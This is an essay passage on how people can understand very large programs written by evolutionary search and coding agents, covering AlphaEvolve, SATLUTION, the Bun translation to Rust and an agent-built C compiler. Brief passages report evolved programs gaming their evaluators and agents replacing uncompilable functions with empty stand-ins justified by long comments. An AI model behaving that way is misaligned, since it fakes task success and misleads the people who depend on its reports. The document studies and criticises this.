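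Unlike the program, the theorem explains why the construction works and extends to bases other than 2, and other mathematicians can use it without the code. *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026) already contains a new proof that these permutations form hypercubes. But the theorem explains only what the program does for powers of 2, the part that mattered. It doesn't cover the other sizes the program also had to do well on.

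The scoring made the idea harder to find. The search logs contain earlier programs that computed exactly these two permutations for powers of 2. The final program did not descend from them, because they did very badly on other sizes, and the only powers of 2 between 10 and 50 are 16 and 32. Ellenberg and colleagues point out that a better score would have credited each size with the program's best result up to that size, since the largest possible *d* never falls as *n* grows. The earlier programs would then have scored well.

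The readers were also experts in this area who had already found the same two permutations for eight items, but they hadn't noticed the binary pattern until they saw from the program that it continued.

### A seven-line rule in production

A scheduling rule produces no finished object that anyone can check, so engineers have to trust the rule itself. AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centres is short enough for them to study closely. Let *c* and *m* be the shares of a machine's free processor capacity and free memory that a job would use. The machine's score is

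−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory, three machines might compare as follows.

| Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 |
| 4 | 16 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 |
| 10 | 10 GB | 0.20 | 0.80 | −5.25 |

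The two fractions *m*/*c* and *c*/*m* add up to 2 if the job uses equal shares and to more otherwise. There is a good reason to avoid unequal shares. The last machine would be left with 8 processors and 2 GB of memory, and few jobs could use those processors, which Novikov and colleagues would call stranded capacity. The reason for the terms *c* and *m* is less obvious, since they favour machines with plenty of room and bin-packing rules such as BestFit do the opposite. The code calls *c* and *m* "residuals", which is slightly misleading because they measure what the job takes, not what it leaves. A reader can also predict that a job requesting no memory would cause a division by zero.

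Nobody could tell from the formula how much capacity it would save, so Google's engineers tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used. They then introduced it across all of Google's data centres, where it recovers 0.7% of computing resources on average. They had preferred code to a neural network partly because they consider interpretability and ease of debugging essential in such a critical system. This argument is reasonable for a seven-line program, because an engineer can recalculate the scores by hand if a job ends up on an unexpected machine.

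### How mathematicians use long programs

Most users of AlphaEvolve do not read its programs closely. For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe access to the system for three months, interviewed them, and analysed their messages and logs. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems of their choice. A run can produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, compared with the hundreds of lines reported in 2025.

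Participants judged whether a run was going well mainly by looking at the plot of scores, the objects the programs produced and pictures of those objects. Bäuerle and colleagues consider it inefficient to check progress by reviewing a program of over 1,000 lines. Short summaries by a language model were vague but helped people decide which programs to examine more closely. Some participants rarely write code, so a picture of a graph or a set of points was easier for them to assess.

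Scores alone can mislead, because programs often exploited gaps in the evaluator. One program defined a new kind of list in which "length" meant something else. One participant said that when a run seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. A sound independent check of the object will catch such tricks, but someone who wants to know how a program got its score has to look at the code.

Participants also wanted to know whether a good result came from a lucky configuration or a new strategy, and what the strategy was, so that they could apply it elsewhere. A picture can suggest an answer, but confirming it may take a lot of work, as the hypercube paper shows. The study lists that paper among its participants' publications.

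The study describes what people did, but it did not test whether they understood any program. Its authors all work at Google DeepMind and had designed the interface to let users judge results without reading code, so it is not surprising that users did so.

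## Reading programs of thousands of lines and more

Programs of this size come from evolutionary searches and from coding agents. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve in 2026 often got evolved programs of thousands of lines. Coding agents are language models that edit files, run commands and react to the results for hours or days. They have written the largest synthesized programs, which have hundreds of thousands of lines.

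How a program was produced affects what a reader can expect to find in it. An agent usually adds a line for a specific purpose, such as making a failing test pass, even if the line serves that purpose badly. A line in an evolved program may have survived only because the rest of the program scored well.

### SATLUTION, a solver evolved across hundreds of files

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland present SATLUTION, the closest successor to AlphaEvolve at this scale. SATLUTION evolves SAT solvers, programs that try to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. The formula (*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *b*) is true whenever *b* is true, so a solver should report it as satisfiable. Adding "and not *b*" makes the formula unsatisfiable, and the solver should then give a proof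 that no setting works.

*AutoSAT* (2024) reports that language models could not write a competitive solver from scratch. The models' programs had fewer than 1,000 tokens, while even a very light solver has more than 5,000. SATLUTION avoids this problem by starting from five complete solvers that people had entered in a 2024 competition. In each cycle, one agent plans a change and another edits the files. If the new solver gives correct answers, SATLUTION runs it on 400 formulas and keeps it if it does better than the current best solver.

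After about 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues ran the best solvers on problems from the 2025 competition, which the search had not used. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344 of them, compared with 334 for the competition's winner on the same machines. The changes to the solvers came to 12,774 lines of C and C++ and made the code more than 10,000 lines longer. Long searches over whole repositories may therefore add far more code than the short runs in EvoTrace did.

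Yu and colleagues can explain many of the additions separately. Vivification, for example, shortens the solver's stored conditions. They found that doing it aggressively speeds up proofs that a formula is unsatisfiable but slows down the search for a solution when there is one. This local understanding is enough to predict which formulas will take longer to solve if someone makes vivification more aggressive.

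The whole solver is much harder to predict, partly because the search added components called bandits. A bandit tries several settings while the solver is running and uses the ones that work well more and more often. Bandits in the evolved solvers control how much vivification to do, when to restart the solver's search and which stored conditions to delete. A reader may know what vivification does and still not know how much of it the solver will do on a particular formula, because that depends on how well each setting has worked so far in the run.

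Yu and colleagues say that they could not easily isolate the effect of any one addition because the implementations are so entangled. The main obstacle was probably the difficulty of removing one component cleanly when others depend on it, rather than computing time. Yu and colleagues list nine techniques and lessons. If each were a removable component, there would be 46 versions to test: the full solver and every version with one or two components removed. Their computers could test two versions at once in at most 5,000 seconds, so all 46 would take at most about 32 hours.

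The search leaves good records. Each version must include one file on what the agent expected from its changes, one on what it changed and one on the results. Together with the agents' rules and other notes, these records fill 27,593 lines, more than twice as many as the changes to the solvers. But the first file is a prediction, like the descriptions in EoH, and the results are for the whole solver. If an agent makes three changes at once and the score rises, readers can't tell from the files which change was responsible.

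A reader also needs to know when the agents made a change. At first they aimed mainly to solve as many formulas as possible and concentrated on unsatisfiable ones. After cycle 33 they also received a score that rewards speed, and the emphasis moved to satisfiable formulas. The same kind of edit could therefore have had a different purpose in cycle 20 than in cycle 50.

The people who ran the search can't fill all these gaps. They say they have limited knowledge of the solvers' internals, though they helped with memory errors and wrong answers and steered the overall strategy in the later cycles.

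### A translation of half a million lines

Bun is a tool that runs and packages JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the Rust version has about 780,000. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, the language model that did the translation.

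Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the result into a guide. A second guide covered how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. The agents tried the method on three files before translating all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. At least two other copies checked each copy's code for mistakes, usually seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them.

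Sumner read much of the code side by side with the original, but his main task was to check that the reviewing agents were catching real differences and enforcing the guides. When he noticed a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one stage, when functions would not compile, agents replaced them with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

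A translation is much easier to understand than a new program of the same length, because readers can use the original as a guide. The agents that translated Bun from Zig to Rust kept the structure and most of the names, and Sumner argues that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust code. That is reasonable for the team that had maintained Bun for years, but a newcomer knows neither of the two large codebases.

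Even for the team, the resemblance was sometimes misleading. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, faults that the translation introduced and the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One of them, simplified, looked like this:

```
assert(insert(file) == expected)           // Zig
debug_assert!(insert(file) == expected)    // Rust
```

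In Zig, the program always inserts the file and then checks the result. In Rust, the compiler removes the entire second line from the version that users receive, so the program never inserts the file. The developers' own test version still worked. A reader who judged the two lines equivalent would have been wrong about the behaviour, despite reading every word correctly.

Another regression came from the size of the blocks that stored long file names. The translated code used blocks of 64 entries, while the original used much larger ones. A comment marked 64 as a placeholder, but nobody replaced it. The smaller blocks lowered the maximum number of such names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Here comparison with the original did help, since a reader who put the two numbers side by side could see the mistake without knowing anything else about Bun.

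Nineteen faults are few for a program this large, but the figure includes only faults found by July 2026, about two months after the team adopted the Rust code.

### A compiler with no original

The clearest example of a large program without a human-written guide is a C compiler, which translates C programs into instructions for a processor. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 agents write it in early 2026. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of Rust and can compile the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

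Carlini specified some of the design, such as a common internal form that several optimization steps could work on, and put most of his effort into the tests. The agents chose their own tasks. They began every session with no memory of earlier ones, so like any new reader, they had to spend a lot of time finding their way around the program. To help with this, Carlini had them keep extensive README and progress files. They also often wrote code for something the program could already do, so he gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates.

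Towards the end, new features and repairs frequently broke parts of the compiler that had worked before. This suggests that the agents understood the part they were changing better than its effects elsewhere. Carlini added stricter tests to catch such breakage, but he could not remove several of the compiler's limitations. Some pairs of Linux files also failed when the agents' compiler handled both, although each file worked when the established compiler GCC handled the other. Checking one file at a time could not have revealed this problem.

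An expert can still form an opinion of such a program. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Compilers usually have the same stages in the same order, so an experienced reader knows roughly what to look for in each part. Carlini himself considers the code reasonable but well below what an expert Rust programmer would write. Lattner and Carlini were judging the code's quality, which did not require them to predict what the compiler would do with a difficult program.

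### How long it would take to read everything

Suppose a careful reader gets through 200 to 400 lines an hour. This range is an assumption for the arithmetic and isn't based on measurements of evolved or agent-written code.

| Program | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Typical FunSearch heuristic | 20 | 3–6 minutes |
| AlphaEvolve file | 300 | 45–90 minutes |
| Long evolved program | 5,000 | 12.5–25 hours |
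| SATLUTION's changes | 12,774 | 32–64 hours |
| C compiler | 100,000 | 250–500 hours |
| Bun in Zig | 535,496 | 1,340–2,680 hours |
| Bun in Rust | 780,000 | 1,950–3,900 hours |

At 40 hours a week, one person would need about one to two years to read the Rust version of Bun. At their fastest, the agents translating Bun wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and each minute's output would take one person 3 to 6.5 hours to read.

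The true reading rate could be several times higher or lower. Participants in Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment averaged roughly 1,250 lines an hour, though they sometimes overestimated how much they had understood. At the other extreme, two specialists needed a series of experiments to understand the five lines of c14. A mechanical translation probably has a lot of repetitive code, which people should read at close to the faster rate.

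A reader can sometimes skip most of the code. In Rust, programmers must mark any passage where the compiler can't rule out certain memory errors. In Bun, these passages total about 27,000 lines, or 4% of the code, and would take 68 to 135 hours to read. Reading only these passages makes sense for someone worried about memory errors, but it would not have revealed the missing file insertion.

### Why hours understate the problem

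The time it takes to read a program grows in proportion to its length, but the number of pairs of parts that could interact grows much faster. A program with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs, so Bun's 1,448 original files form more than a million.

Interfaces limit this growth. An interface is the limited set of ways in which one part of a program can affect another, such as the inputs and outputs of a function. A program of 5,000 lines has about 12.5 million pairs of lines. Suppose it consists of 50 modules of 100 lines each, which affect one another only through their interfaces. Each module has 4,950 pairs of lines, and there are 1,225 pairs of modules. This gives 50 × 4,950 + 1,225 = 248,725 pairs to consider, about a fiftieth as many.

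The saving depends on the modules really being separate. If all 50 can change one shared variable, a reader again has to consider how any line might affect any other. The bandits in SATLUTION's solvers have a similar effect, since they adjust one component based on the whole solver's performance. The Bun translation, by contrast, added some separation. The Zig code had been a single unit, but Sumner had the agents divide the Rust code into about 100 packages, and Rust does not allow circular dependencies between packages. Removing the existing circular dependencies exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, an indication of how many connections the old structure had allowed.

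### How professionals cope with large systems

Programmers worked on systems too large to read in full long before language models could write code. Wyrich and colleagues cite estimates that developers spend between 30% and 70% of their working time on understanding code. They distinguish *bottom-up comprehension*, where a reader starts with the lines of code and works out what they are for, from *top-down comprehension*, where a reader starts with expectations from documents and knowledge of the field and refines them until they match particular pieces of code. All 95 experiments in their review tested bottom-up comprehension, so they provide little evidence about top-down comprehension, which is almost unavoidable in a large system.

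Anneliese von Mayrhauser and Marie Vans observed professionals at work on large systems. Feitelson describes three of their sessions, each two hours long. One programmer was adapting programs to a new operating system, another was fixing a bug, and a third was looking for the right place to insert new code. None of these jobs required understanding the whole system. A person reading at the assumed rate would cover 400 to 800 lines in two hours, so such jobs are possible only if the programmer can quickly find the few hundred lines that matter.

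Documents, the history of changes and colleagues who know the code all help with this search. Synthesized programs often do well on the first two:

| Program | Documents | History | People to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATLUTION's solvers | Expectations, changes and results for every version | About 70 versions | Authors of the original solvers, about the original code |
| Bun in Rust | Two translation guides and the Zig code | 6,502 commits | The team that maintained the Zig code |
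| C compiler | README and progress files | Full record of changes | Carlini, about the tests and overall design |

A large synthesized program has no human author who remembers why a given part was written as it was. Feitelson points out that programmers know what their code is for, so it may depend on knowledge, assumptions and constraints that they never wrote down. With human-written code, a colleague can often supply these. When an agent wrote the code, the assumptions may have been in a session that has ended. Someone can ask a language model to explain the code, but in a new session the model has only the files that any other reader has, so it must infer the original reasons.

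### When output doubles and reviewers don't

Code review normally ensures that at least one person besides the author has looked at a change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to code review at a software company whose technical head had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer proposes to the shared code.

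The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. This increase includes the effects of company-wide changes, and He and colleagues' main estimate of the gain associated with AI is smaller, a factor of 1.46. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose by half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled.

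| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. If reviewers had taken as much care with each change as before, the number of comments should have risen too. A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to understand the change, though, since an obvious change may need no comment.

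Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that their measures miss many defects and don't assess how easy the code will be to maintain. Nobody tested whether the engineers understood the code, so a gradual loss of understanding could have gone unnoticed.

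*On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects, where most pull requests written by people together with AI were closed without explicit review. About two thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing, and these were accepted faster and with less scrutiny than core members' pull requests. In such cases, perhaps neither the person submitting a change nor the person accepting it knows the surrounding code well.

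### Do developers understand the code that AI writes for them?

Few experiments have directly tested how well people understand programs of this length. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, and did not make them significantly faster on average. The impairment may well be smaller for people who already know the library.

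A controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues had a more reassuring result. Developers who had to extend code that someone else had written with AI found it no harder to maintain than other code. The two findings are compatible, because AI may produce code that later readers can follow as easily as any other, while the person who requested it, whom coworkers would normally ask about it, learns less than they would have by writing it.

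Some people at AI companies say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code any more, and an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. These are individual remarks, and people may mention such days because they are unusual. Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects and found more code and fewer human review comments per line.

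### Does anyone understand large systems anyway?

It would be unfair to hold synthesized programs to a standard that human-written systems don't meet. In He and colleagues' study, the company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines in two years. At the assumed rate, one person would need 16,250 to 32,500 hours to read all 6.5 million lines, or roughly 8 to 16 years of full-time work. The company sells working software even though nobody there understands every line of its code.

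Local understanding is also enough for many purposes. An engineer who wants to correct a misprinted message in Bun does not need to know how it manages memory, and a programmer can use a compiler for decades without reading any of its code. If the rest of a program behaves as its interfaces specify, a person can study only the part that needs changing. Tests and proofs can provide evidence for some of that behaviour without anyone reading the code behind it.

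This argument works well against the demand that one person understand everything, but it is a weaker defence of code that nobody has understood. If 300 engineers divided 6.5 million lines among themselves, each would need 54 to 108 hours to read their share, so a large staff can collectively know a large system. The person who wrote each part also usually understood it at the time. People leave and forget, so some old human-written code no longer has anyone who understands it. But when agents write a program in two weeks under one person's supervision, most parts may never have had anyone who understood them.

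Bodkin and colleagues propose a standard that takes this into account. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the team responsible for it. Team members could use AI to find and display things, but would have to answer the questions themselves. The team would pass if, for each important aspect of the work, at least one member could explain it.

A large system has too many parts to examine them all, so the auditors would take a sample. If a fraction *f* of the parts would fail and the auditors pick *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

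1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If a quarter of the parts would fail an audit, 17 audits are enough to find a failing part with 99% probability. If only one part in twenty would fail, it takes 90. A manager could therefore discover with relatively few audits that a team no longer understands much of its code, but would need many more to find the one module that nobody can explain.

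## Shortening, explaining or not reading the program

When nobody can explain a program, there are five main ways to proceed, and people can combine them.

| Choice | Main cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a simpler program | A slightly lower score | The program works only with the exact data used in the search |
| Delete parts of the program | A run of the evaluator for every attempted deletion | Behaviour changes on inputs outside the tests |
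| Reorganise the code | New functions to learn | Readers have to open every function to follow the main code |
| Have a language model explain it | Time to check the explanation | Predictions based on the explanation are wrong |
| Check the results without reading the code | A reliable checker, test set or proof | Conditions change and nobody knows what to alter |

### Choosing the simplest program that is good enough

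*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors, using data from games of 300 rounds against 15 computer opponents. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that predict a player's next move from the earlier rounds. The search scored each program on its accuracy and Halstead effort, with lower effort counting as simpler.

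The accuracy score is roughly the average probability that a program gives to the move the player actually made, so random guessing scores 1/3. Many programs were almost equally accurate but differed widely in effort. Wang and colleagues therefore interpreted the simplest program that predicted well, even if another was slightly more accurate. They started from the *Pareto frontier*, which contains every program that no other program beats on one score while at least matching it on the other. If ℓ(*φ*) is the accuracy of program *φ*, they took the simplest program on the frontier with

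ℓ(*φ*) > ℓmax − 0.005,

where ℓmax is the accuracy of the best program. The sacrifice was therefore always less than 0.005. For the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chosen program scored 0.491, so they gave up at most about 3% of the improvement over random guessing.

The chosen programs are still fairly long. Those for people and for the two Gemini models have about 55 to 75 lines as printed, after the researchers removed comments by hand for readability. But their structures are easy to compare. The program for people keeps three numbers about the opponent, one for how often it has played each move. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps nine, for how often each move has followed each of the three moves, and the one for GPT 5.1 keeps 27. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference is why the stronger models won more often than people did. For example, an opponent that cycles through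 rock, paper and scissors plays each a third of the time, so predicting its next move requires a record of which move follows which.

This conclusion depends partly on the selection rule, which would have selected a simpler program with three numbers even if one with nine had predicted people's moves better by 0.004. The safer conclusion is that the extra detail improved predictions enough to keep it for Gemini but not for people, at least among the programs the search found. The program for people also has a setting for how quickly old moves lose influence. At its maximum, the three numbers record only the opponent's latest move, so a reader needs the fitted value as well as the code to know what the program stores.

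A program may also be simple because it relies on details of the data, which Halstead effort doesn't measure. The program for people counts a reward of exactly 0.3 as a win, −0.1 as a loss and anything else as a tie. If someone multiplied all the payoffs by ten and passed them to the program unchanged, it would count every round as a tie. Wang and colleagues tried larger payoffs with the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does arithmetic on the reward, and its accuracy fell only from 0.491 to 0.462. The program for people would probably do much worse.

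The method builds on *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), which adapted FunSearch to find programs that describe how people and animals learn from rewards. These programs beat the best existing cognitive models on data from three species, and Castro and colleagues treat them as hypotheses about how the learning works. According to Wang and colleagues, that search optimized mainly for accuracy. Simplicity matters more when the program is a hypothesis, because scientists have to state the idea clearly before they can test it in a new experiment.

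Even a program with a simple structure may contain numbers that mean nothing on their own. Suppose a program multiplies the value of a win by a sensitivity setting, and uses neither anywhere else. Doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data can't determine either number. Cognitive scientists call such parameters unidentifiable. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds checks for identifiability and causal consistency to the search. It also compares the fitted numbers with outside measures of people's cognitive traits.

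### Other ways to get a simpler program

A search can optimize any measurable quality as a second goal, but this makes programs readable only to the extent that the measure reflects readability. Yao, Liu and colleagues present MEoH in *Multi-Objective Evolution of Heuristic Using Large Language Model* (2025). It extends EoH to return a set of heuristics with different compromises between two goals. They mention readability as a quality that earlier searches neglected, but their main experiments used running time as the second goal. On bin-packing lists of 5,000 to 100,000 items, with bins of capacity 100, their heuristic used on average 0.71% more bins than a theoretical minimum and took 20 seconds, compared with 0.56% more bins and 170 seconds for EoH's.

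Fast code can be hard to understand. The scheduling rule with the unexplained 870 would run very quickly, and so would a table of a thousand unexplained numbers. MEoH may help readers in another way, because it compares the syntax of its programs and keeps ones that are built differently, whereas EoH's final programs were much more alike. A reader who can't understand one program is more likely to understand another if it uses a different idea.

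Demanding simple programs during the search can harm the search itself as well as the final score. Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) note in *EvoSpeak* that strong limits on size can reduce the variety of programs or discard useful building blocks too early. A long program may be a necessary step towards a better short one. An alternative is to search without these limits, save the programs, and apply the rule from the rock-paper-scissors study afterwards. This requires no further searching, but it works only if the search happened to produce a simple program that scores well.

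It may also be worth asking a language model for a new program. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave a model the same prompt repeatedly and kept the best of its independent answers. With a budget of $20 per problem, this matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. A variant that included some earlier working programs in the prompt did so on six. A program written in one attempt contains no leftovers from earlier versions, so it might be easier to read, but Gideoni and colleagues compared only the programs' scores. Both versions did worse than AlphaEvolve at arranging equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, reaching 438 spheres compared with AlphaEvolve's 593.

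### Deleting code after the search

Even if only one program will do, it may contain parts it doesn't need. In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) automatically removed such parts from programs made by older genetic programming. Their basic procedure deletes a few random pieces, runs the shorter program on the training cases, and keeps the deletion if the errors are exactly the same as before. It repeats this many times.

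They found that smaller programs tended to do better on new inputs, and that simplifying a program could significantly improve its chances of solving cases it had not seen. This may seem surprising, since the procedure never changes the results on the training cases. But a piece of code can be inactive on those cases and do harm elsewhere. Suppose that a search produced this version of the printer rule:

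```python
def priority(wait, pages):
    if pages == 0:
        return 0
    if pages == 37:
        return -5
    return wait / pages
```

The simplifier cannot distinguish a useless exception from a useful one if the tests never trigger either. If the office's records contain no 37-page document, the simplifier can delete the strange exception for that length, and the rule then gives such documents a sensible score. But if the records also contain no empty documents, it can delete the check for zero pages, and the next empty document will crash the program.

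Someone should compare the original and shortened programs on many different new inputs, including unlikely ones, and check individual decisions as well as the total score. Any difference shows which deleted code had an effect. A reader can then decide whether that effect was desirable, which is much easier than explaining the whole program.

The time needed to simplify a program depends mainly on the evaluator. Each attempt may take seconds for a bin-packing heuristic, but trying to delete each line once in a 300-line search program that runs for 1,000 seconds would take about 83 hours on one machine. Deleting single lines also misses some useless code. If one line adds 1 to a value and a later line subtracts it again, removing either one changes the result, so the simplifier has to remove both at once.

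Deleting code leaves the reader less to explain, but does not explain the code that remains. A simplifier could have found the ten redundant lines in the bin-packing heuristic c12, but not the reason they are redundant, which is that an empty bin is always available.

### Turning repeated code into named functions

Most of a long program may be necessary but badly organised. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduces a system that builds a library of functions that many programs can share. A language model first writes programs for a set of tasks. A compression algorithm then finds repeated patterns in these programs and turns them into functions. The functions have no meaningful names at first, so the language model writes a name and description for each based on how the programs use it.

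The names also helped the language model use the functions in later programs, so the system solved more tasks. This is evidence that the names were informative to a model, but not that they let people predict what the programs would do.

Such systems decide which functions to create by minimizing *description length*, the length of the library plus the length of all the programs rewritten to use it. Suppose a pattern of 40 symbols occurs five times, for a total of 200 symbols. Moving it into a function with a 5-symbol header takes 45 symbols, and the five calls take 6 each, so the total falls to 75. For a pattern of 10 symbols that occurs twice, the same change would increase the total from 20 to 27.

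The shorter version can be denser, because each call now stands for 40 symbols of computation that the reader may have to look up. The problem is worse if the five passages were only similar, because the function then needs extra inputs for their differences, as in `adjust(x, 3, True, 0.8)`. The reader must find out what each input changes, whereas the longer version showed each case separately. A new function helps most when it corresponds to an idea that readers know or can learn once, like the pairs in noughts and crosses.

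*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes Librarian, which has a language model propose several ways of reorganising a group of programs into a shared library. It discards versions that fail the tests and keeps one with a low description length. Librarian calculates this length from probabilities instead of counting symbols:

*D* = −log₂ *p*(library) − Σᵢ log₂ *p*(programᵢ | library).

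Here *p* is the probability that a language model assigns to the code. A long but predictable name adds little to *D*, while a short, cryptic expression can add a lot. This reduces the incentive to write short, obscure code.

Kovačič and colleagues also asked people to judge reorganised code, and found that description length matched people's preferences better than the other measures in the comparison. That supports using description length to choose between versions of a program, but preferring a version doesn't show that people understood it.

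### Having a language model explain the program

A language model can explain the code without changing it, which takes seconds and can't break anything. Xu and colleagues' EvoSpeak uses one to explain rules for factory scheduling, where jobs arrive unpredictably and a rule decides which job each machine does next. Genetic programming evolves these rules as deeply nested formulas. The language model helps write the starting rules from patterns in earlier successful ones, and after the search it turns the final formula into a plain-language report. It takes no part in the search itself, so it doesn't have to be called at every step.

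Xu and colleagues present the reports as a way to increase transparency and trust, but an inaccurate report could lead a factory manager to trust a rule in conditions where it performs badly.

*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the history of a search. Its interface shows all the programs in a run as a tree, summarizes the strategies the search has used, and lets users ask a language model about any program or the differences between two. The model can attach comments to particular lines. Users can also suggest a change, combine two programs, or stop the search from building on a particular program.

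In a test of EvoMaestro, 12 people with experience in algorithm design or optimization each used it and ShinkaEvolve's own web interface, on two different tasks. They looked for promising programs, described the strategies and tried to find weaknesses, then rated each interface.

| Measure | ShinkaEvolve interface | EvoMaestro |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, average rating out of 7 | 4.65 | 6.20 |
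| Usability, average rating out of 7 | 4.61 | 6.31 |
| Workload, median (lower is better) | 4.25 | 3.08 |

All the differences in the table favour EvoMaestro, and the question-answering feature had the highest rating of any single item. However, the ratings are self-reported, and the study did not measure whether participants' descriptions of the strategies were correct, so the higher ratings could partly reflect greater confidence. Three of the 12 participants had also taken part in the earlier interviews that shaped the design.

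In a longer demonstration, a researcher on the team used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over seven days. He noticed that the best program never ran for more than 20 seconds, although it was allowed 50. He suggested that it keep searching until just before the limit, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. He got the idea from the measured running times, which he could trust without relying on an explanation of the code.

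A summary of a search may repeat the language model's earlier mistakes. EvoMaestro's map groups programs by the reasons the model gave when it wrote them, so two programs with similar reasons can appear close together even if their code does different things. Users can switch to a map based on the code. Liang and colleagues warn that generated explanations may be plausible but incorrect, and that experts may miss the errors, especially outside their field.

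### Testing an explanation by making predictions

Someone can write a fluent but wrong explanation by trusting the names in a program. The rock-paper-scissors programs provide an example. Wang and colleagues' summary says that the program for people includes *stickiness*, a tendency to repeat one's own last move. With shorter names and most details removed, the relevant part of the code works like this:

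```python
def next_move(choice, state):
    scores = learned_values(choice, state)
    scores[state.last] += stickiness
    state.last = choice
    return scores, state
```

The input `choice` is the move the player has just made. The program adds the bonus before it updates `state.last`, which at that point still holds the move from the round before, so the bonus goes to the move before last. If a person plays rock and then paper, a positive bonus makes the program predict rock, while the summary implies that it predicts paper.

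A simple run can distinguish between these two explanations. With all the learned values set to 0 and the bonus set to 1, the standard conversion from scores to probabilities gives the favoured move a probability of *e*/(*e* + 2), or about 58%, and each of the others about 21%. The favoured move will be paper if the summary is right, but rock according to the code as printed.

The summary also lists stickiness for the Gemini 2.5 Flash program, but the printed code contains only the opposite, a bias that always counts against repeating the last move. Neither discrepancy affects the main finding about how much information each program stores about the opponent. Still, they show that careful researchers can misdescribe programs of moderate length, even ones selected for simplicity.

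A reader can test a program's explanation in the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it. The reader finds a case where the explanation and a reasonable alternative give different answers, writes down the expected result, and then runs the program. The reader can also change something described as important to see whether the behaviour changes as expected, then change something described as irrelevant to see whether the behaviour stays the same.

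Some of the earlier checks are useful here too, such as replacing the program's names with meaningless ones or, as in LINT, having a model rebuild the program from the explanation.

### Using the program without understanding it

Some programs aren't worth explaining. Someone who only needs the object a program produces can verify the object and ignore the code. For FunSearch's cap set of 512 points, any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can check all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set. This proves that a cap set of that size exists, but not that it is the largest possible. It also doesn't show what the program would produce in nine dimensions.

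Sometimes users can check every result while the program is in use. For example, a fairly simple program can verify a SAT solver's proof that a formula has no solution. Even if nobody understands the solver, this check protects users from wrong answers, though not from slow ones.

These guarantees depend on the checker. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Alex Novikov of the FunSearch team recalls that the search sometimes tried to exploit the objective instead of solving the problem. Someone other than the evaluator's author should therefore write the final check from the problem's definition, because a copy of the evaluator's rules would have the same gaps.

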